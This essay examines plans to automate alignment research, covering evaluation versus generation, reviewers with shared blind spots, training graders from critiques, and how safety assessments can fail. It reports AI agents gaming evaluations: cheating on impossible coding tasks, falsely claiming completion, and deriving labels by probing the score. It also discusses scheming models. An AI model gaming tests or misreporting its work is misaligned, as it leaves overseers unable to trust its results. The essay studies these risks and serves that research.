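The model's directions could be generated with a procedure from *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026). A model proposes several broad directions for a task in a single planning step, and later attempts are divided evenly among them. This differs from the list that failed in the April study because the model would name areas to explore and leave the specific ideas for later.

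If loose directions from experts, the model and a random draw all helped equally, the benefit would come from having the agents explore different directions, and a random draw could replace the expert. If the model's directions beat the random ones and matched the experts', agents could generate good research directions when asked, even though they don't do so unprompted. If the experts' directions were the best, people would be contributing knowledge that the agents lack. If loose human directions helped but detailed proposals did not, that would show that the two studies disagreed mainly because they gave the agents different forms of help.

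Only half of the teams should have a literature survey. If human directions helped only the teams without one, the survey would be substituting for the expert's directions. Each kind of team would need at least ten runs, because the agents within a team share their findings and so count as one observation.

The final scores should come from data that the agents can't query. To separate generation from selection, the researchers could also retest a random sample of each team's rejected methods on that data and check whether any does much better than the one the team chose.

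The August set-up would be cheaper to start with. Chen and colleagues estimate that model calls cost about $4 per agent per hour, so a team of five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960. Testing five kinds of team, each with and without a survey, with ten runs per condition, would require 100 teams and cost about $96,000, plus the computing for training. At the April study's $18,000 per team, the same design would cost $1.8 million.

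## What plans to automate alignment research require

The best-known plan for automating alignment research has AI propose ideas and people choose among them. In *Alignment MVP* (2022), Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, suggested building a minimum viable product (MVP) for alignment, an AI system just good enough to help align more capable ones. His plan doesn't require people to have fundamentally new ideas, as long as they can recognise a good proposal. Leike found it much easier to judge an alignment idea than to think of one. He asked what the best of 100 ideas from a future language model would look like, or the best of a million.

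OpenAI adopted a version of this plan in 2023. *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an AXRP podcast interview, describes a new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever that aimed to solve alignment for superintelligent AI in four years. The team planned to first build a trustworthy, human-level AI alignment researcher and then use it to solve the rest of the problem.

A million ideas would give much better coverage than 100, but at ten minutes per idea, one person would need about 80 working years to read them all. If one idea in 10,000 were good, a reader who wrongly approved just 1% of the bad ideas would end up with about 10,000 bad ideas and at most 100 good ones. People could choose from a pool this large only if an accurate filter or a quick test had already removed nearly all of the ideas.

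Other versions of the plan ask more of the AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sets the goal as AI that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. That includes generating ideas as well as selecting them. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describe a gradual handover. The table sets out their division of labour and the ability that each step requires:

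| Step | Ability required | Who does it early on | Who does it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a line of research | Generation | People | Agents |
| Decide which lines get resources | Selection | People | People |
| Define a measure of progress | Generation | People | Agents |
| Find a method that improves the measure | Generation, then selection by score | Agents | Agents |
| Work out what the results imply about safety | Both | People | Mostly agents |
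| Combine the evidence into a verdict on the next model | Both | People | Increasingly agents, with people reviewing |

Early on, people supply much of the coverage by setting the research directions, so agents only have to fill in methods. Later, the agents' own coverage limits what the effort can find, however well people choose. If AI turns out to be good only at selecting ideas, people will have to keep supplying them, and research can't go faster than people come up with new ones.

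Recent statements by the companies mostly describe the early stage. Wen and colleagues, in their April 2026 study of weak-to-strong supervision at Anthropic, want to hand well-specified problems to agents so that researchers have more time for vaguer and riskier ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents finished 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. An agent that completes an assigned experiment counts as successful even if an engineer came up with the experiment, so these figures don't measure how many of the ideas came from AI.

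### The case that choosing is easier

The plan to have AI propose ideas and people choose among them depends on three premises: some of the AI's ideas are good, people can recognise a good idea with less effort than it would take to think of it, and their judgments are accurate enough to act on. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike argues mainly for the second, which he sums up as "evaluation is easier than generation".

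His examples come from many fields. Most computer scientists believe many mathematical problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Football fans can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in. Shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build, and companies judge their employees' work in a fraction of the time it takes to do.

Peer review is the example closest to alignment research. Writing a NeurIPS paper may take over 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. When two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77% of the decisions. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers, they would agree 62.5% of the time by choosing at random, and 77% agreement would mean that each rejected 46% of the papers the other accepted. Reviewers also had no way to find out whether the decisions they agreed on were right.

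Leike's stronger argument is that if alignment research were as hard to evaluate as to produce, a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to solve it again. Human research would face the same difficulty, so that difficulty would not be a reason to distrust AI research in particular.

The principle works best where a machine can do the checking. Leike imagines an AI system that proves theorems, with a proof checker that rejects every invalid proof. Wen and colleagues' automatic score helped them nearly as much, and they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than inventing them would have taken.

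Leike also lists exceptions. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is yours. Someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor in a model, and a reviewer who has never heard of this trick will miss it. If a reviewer can't run some code because they suspect it is malicious, writing new code may be easier than finding the flaw.

Carlsmith tries to identify where in alignment research the principle holds. Some work aims to improve a number, such as a model's rate of sycophancy. Other work resembles ordinary science, in which people interpret experiments and test their interpretations with more experiments. He calls the rest conceptual research, meaning work that neither experiments nor formal methods can do much to check. Einstein's theory of relativity introduced new concepts but doesn't count, because others could test its predictions.

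People have a good record of judging ordinary science and a much weaker one in philosophy and futurism. Carlsmith is therefore fairly optimistic about automating empirical alignment research, and would use large amounts of it to find better ways to evaluate conceptual work. He acknowledges that deciding whether a particular system is safe is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many different results into one estimate of risk.

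### Objections from John Wentworth and others

Alignment researcher John Wentworth's first objection to Leike's plan was that training an AI to write proposals that look promising to people also rewards proposals that fool them. He raised it in *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), a discussion of the plan on the forum LessWrong. Another participant illustrated the problem with hypothetical numbers. If 2^200 possible texts look like promising alignment proposals and 2^100 of them are correct, a promising text picked at random has a one-in-2^100 chance of being correct, and judging by appearance can't improve those odds.

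Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that the same argument would count against proposals by people too. He said it also implies that a reviewer's skill hardly matters until it is almost perfect, which he thought obviously wrong. Wentworth agreed that this was the crux. He added that people can trust a human proposal partly because they know something about the thinking behind it, while an AI could more easily fake a line of reasoning that people would follow.

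Christiano's argument about counting is stronger than Wentworth's, because no system picks at random from everything that looks promising. The odds depend on how the system learned to write proposals. But that supports Wentworth's wider point, since a system trained to win human approval may well have worse odds than one that mainly imitates good research.

In the same discussion, Leike thought it unlikely that people could tell good proposals from bad ones unaided, but he was more optimistic that people with AI assistance would be better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. He also thought it much more important to avoid accepting bad proposals than to catch every good one, because more computing power can make up for good ideas that reviewers wrongly reject.

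Cryptography shows why avoiding bad proposals is difficult. One participant argued that recognising a good cipher is easier than inventing one, and that the same is true of attacks on ciphers. Another guessed in reply that designing AES, a widely used cipher, took about a tenth of the effort that people had spent learning which attacks a cipher must resist. Even then, nobody could prove that AES was secure. Recognising an attack may well be easier than inventing it, but someone has to think of it first. Evaluating a proposal therefore also involves generating ways it might fail.

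Wentworth developed this concern in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). He starts from a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. A client who understands so little can't choose a good expert or ask useful questions. Worse, the client may not notice when the work has failed, which would leave the failure uncorrected. Wentworth concludes that people who hope to delegate alignment research should get better at it themselves. A later reviewer of the post replies that people can still understand ideas they couldn't have invented, so a cautious client who takes one step at a time may benefit.

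In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth argues that most things in his house are worse than they need to be, in ways he didn't know to look for when he bought them. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who shares much of Christiano's view, replies that Wentworth is arguing against a different claim. Hidden flaws in a refrigerator show that checking isn't easy, but not that building a better one would be easier than noticing them.

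Wentworth answers that one property is enough to block the plan if people's survival depends on it and they can't verify it. His candidates include whether a system is strategically deceiving people and whether it is building another AI. Mark Xu, another participant, replies that people can detect some forms of deception, and that what they find is evidence about whether their training method produces deceptive systems.

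Shah and Wentworth can both be right, because the plan requires people to choose which ideas to try and to decide whether to release a powerful model. A mistake in choosing an idea wastes an experiment, so it is enough that judging ideas takes less effort than coming up with them. That is not enough for a release decision, because checking a model may take a hundredth of the effort of building it and still miss a critical flaw. Leike's examples are good support for letting people choose experiments, but much weaker support for relying on them to certify that a system is safe.

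### Errors that nobody notices

Bowkis and colleagues concentrate on that final verdict, which they call an overall safety assessment. It estimates the probability that the next model isn't scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Each generation of agents helps assess the next model, which joins the research if the assessment is good enough. They set aside the possibilities that agents sabotage the work and that nobody finds a solution, and argue that even honest agents could produce a convincing assessment that is disastrously wrong.

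Their argument depends on the kind of task. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, though people can still judge some of them reliably, such as whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous tasks are those they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgment is systematically wrong.

A safety assessment requires at least two tasks of this kind. Nobody can safely release a powerful model to see whether it does serious harm, so researchers have to measure substitutes, such as its answers on an honesty test, and judge what these imply. They then have to combine many results that may depend on the same assumptions. Suppose ten papers by agents each give evidence that the next model isn't scheming, and all ten rely on one theory of how models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten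 conclusions may be unsupported, even if each paper reported its results correctly.

Human researchers make such errors too. Physicists believed for decades that an ether carried light, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Researchers correct mistakes like this by continuing to test and revise their theories. But a mistake in a safety assessment might not be noticed until a misaligned model is already in use.

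Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to spot than errors in human research. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. Copies of one model share weights and training data, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Agents can also produce more papers than people can read carefully, and may eventually use arguments that people can't follow.

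The evidence for this is indirect. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks in 29% of samples. Both models are now out of date. More importantly, people caught these errors, so the results show that agents produce misleading work but not how much of it goes unnoticed. Bowkis and colleagues suggest measuring this by having one team use agents to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team use agents to look for them.

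Undetected errors become more serious when agents take over generating ideas. At present, people invent measures such as the performance gap recovered, and agents try to score better on them. Later, agents would invent both the measures and the research paradigms behind them. A flawed measure does more damage than a flawed method because it affects every project that tries to score well on it, rather than a single result. People would then review agents' work much as a funding body reviews the results of a grant, and might have to judge a research paradigm that none of them had proposed.

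Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies, both unfinished. One is to train agents on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over to harder ones. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests in the hope that it will then design better ones. But existing tests may not measure honesty well, and predicting results is closer to selection, while designing a test requires generation. The forecasting studies showed that a model can be good at predicting which idea will work without having to produce one.

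The other remedy is to divide a hard judgment into parts that people can check, as in a debate between two AI systems. Some parts will still be hard to judge, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another model. Existing methods also combine the parts as steps in a logical argument, but a safety assessment has to combine uncertain estimates that may all be wrong for the same reason.

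### Ten reviewers with a shared blind spot

Adding reviewers helps less when they make the same errors. Suppose ten reviewers check a model for a dangerous failure, and each has a 30% chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.3^10, or about one in 170,000. If they always miss the same failures, the chance is 30%, the same as with one reviewer.

Most real groups would fall somewhere in between. Suppose a fraction s of failures is invisible to every reviewer, and the reviewers are independent on the rest. Then

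chance that all n reviewers miss = s + (1 − s) × m^n

where m = (0.3 − s) / (1 − s), which keeps each reviewer's overall miss rate at 30%.

| Failures invisible to everyone | One reviewer misses | Two reviewers both miss | All ten miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 9.0% | 0.0006% |
| 1% | 30% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 30% | 14.4% | 10.0% |
| 30% | 30% | 30.0% | 30.0% |

A shared blind spot that covers only 1% of failures makes the group about 1,700 times more likely to miss a failure. Testing the reviewers separately would not reveal it, because each misses 30% in every row. Testing them in pairs would barely help, because both would miss 9.5% of failures with the blind spot and 9.0% without it, and telling those rates apart reliably would take more than 10,000 known failures. A test with known failures may also omit the ones that matter, because it can include only failures that someone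 has thought of.

Adding more reviewers of the same kind can't reduce the final column below s, but adding a different kind can. If s is 10%, one outsider who notices 70% of the failures that the others can't see would lower the group's miss rate from 10% to 3%. This is a reason to mix people with models from several companies.

### Training a model to plan alignment experiments

Few people can judge alignment research well, and they can't read everything a model writes during training. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested whether a small amount of expert judgment could be enough to train a model. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to read a proposal for an alignment project and write a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. The proposals, about 300 for training and 60 for testing, came from two programmes for new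 alignment researchers.

A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, played the human expert, critiquing each plan in detail and giving it a score. A second copy of Haiku acted as the grader and supplied the reward during most of the training. As Haiku learned to score well with the grader, the expert's scores rose but eventually began to fall, so Ye and Benton periodically collected new critiques and updated the grader.

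When the expert graded everything, Haiku improved by 18 points. Training against an ordinary Haiku grader achieved 39% of this improvement. Adding a marking guide based on the expert's critiques to the grader's prompt did no better, at about 35%. Training the grader to reproduce the critiques achieved the full improvement with a tenth as many expert judgments.

The critiques themselves seemed to matter. In a parallel experiment on short stories with another small model, a grader trained only on the expert's scores became unreliable within 200 training steps after each update. Critiques include reasons, which probably makes it harder for a model to get a high score with a superficial trick.

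This is good evidence that a weaker model can learn to imitate an expert's selection efficiently. It is less informative about generation, because every task came with a research proposal that someone had already written, so Haiku had to generate an experiment but not the research idea. Nobody ran the experiments, and no human expert rated the plans. Ye and Benton acknowledge that a model is a simplified stand-in for an expert, and they ran each method only once or twice.

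If the method works with human experts, a grader trained on one expert will likely copy that expert's mistakes too, so a thousand copies of the grader would tend to miss the same problems. Training graders on critics who disagree with one another might keep their judgments somewhat independent, but Ye and Benton used a single expert for each task.

### Conceiving the failure to be measured

Wen and colleagues are more optimistic than Bowkis and colleagues about how much agents can already do. After their success on weak-to-strong supervision, they concluded that designing evaluations is replacing proposing and executing ideas as the main bottleneck. People would look for measures on which agents can improve without exploiting the measures' flaws, and agents would do most of the remaining work.

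They also question whether agents need research taste, the ability to sense which ideas are worth pursuing. They argue that if taste only means choosing directions that end up working, a diverse set of attempts may do just as well. For example, an elegant method for estimating which labels are wrong might perform worse than simply training a model on its own answers.

This is plausible when each attempt is quick and a reliable score can identify the best one, because a more diverse set of attempts is more likely to include a good one. It is less plausible when each attempt takes months or no reliable score exists, because someone then has to use taste to choose between ideas before seeing how they turn out. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to make such choices and made them badly.

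Moving the bottleneck to evaluations doesn't remove the need to generate hypotheses either. Before anyone can measure sycophancy, someone has to hypothesize that models give in to what users believe. The evaluation's designer then needs a second hypothesis, that a particular score will go up only when the behaviour really improves. Choosing from a list of known failures is selection, but someone had to generate each item on the list. In Anthropic's August 2026 study, for instance, people had already defined all ten failures and named the benchmarks.

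The April study shows how easily the second hypothesis can be wrong. Wen and colleagues worked hard to make their tests resistant to cheating, but none of them predicted what the agents would do. On the mathematics task, an agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it did not need the weak teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see which worked. Some agents also changed one prediction at a time and used the resulting score to work out the correct label. The researchers tried to fix the tests, but the agents found new ways around them.

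The designers hadn't imagined these tricks, which is a failure of human coverage but also evidence that agents can generate exploits that an evaluation's designers missed. Developers could use this ability by rewarding some agents for breaking a new measure before other agents try to improve their scores on it. This would work best for flaws that raise a score, because the score shows when an agent has found one. Agents would have no such signal for a failure that affects no existing score.

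Failures that nobody has conceived limit a safety assessment just as missing hypotheses limit a scientist who chooses the best of a bad lot. For a model with one dangerous failure,

chance of catching it = chance that someone conceives it × chance that the test then detects it

If evaluators think of 80% of such failures and their tests detect 95% of those, they catch 76%. Perfect tests would raise this only to 80%. This calculation has the same form as the one for success at finding hypotheses, with the list of suspected failures as the candidate pool. Better tests can't make up for failures missing from the list, and people would still have to write that list if agents were good only at running and comparing tests.

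An AI reviewer can't easily certify that the list is complete. In the discussion below Carlsmith's essay, one commenter points out that a person can usually check a system's claim that something specific is missing from an analysis, but not its claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith replies that other fields have much the same problem, since nobody can verify that a model has suggested every useful improvement to AI training either. But a developer who misses such an improvement only gets a slower or weaker system, while one who misses a dangerous failure may release a system that has it.

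Evaluators don't always have to list every failure. A proof checker excludes all invalid proofs, including those with mistakes nobody has imagined, much as Perrin excluded a whole class of causes for Brownian motion. An assessment that could exclude dangerous behaviour this way would depend much less on which failures evaluators had thought of. Someone would still have to define what counts as dangerous, and a proof checker can't check whether that definition is complete.
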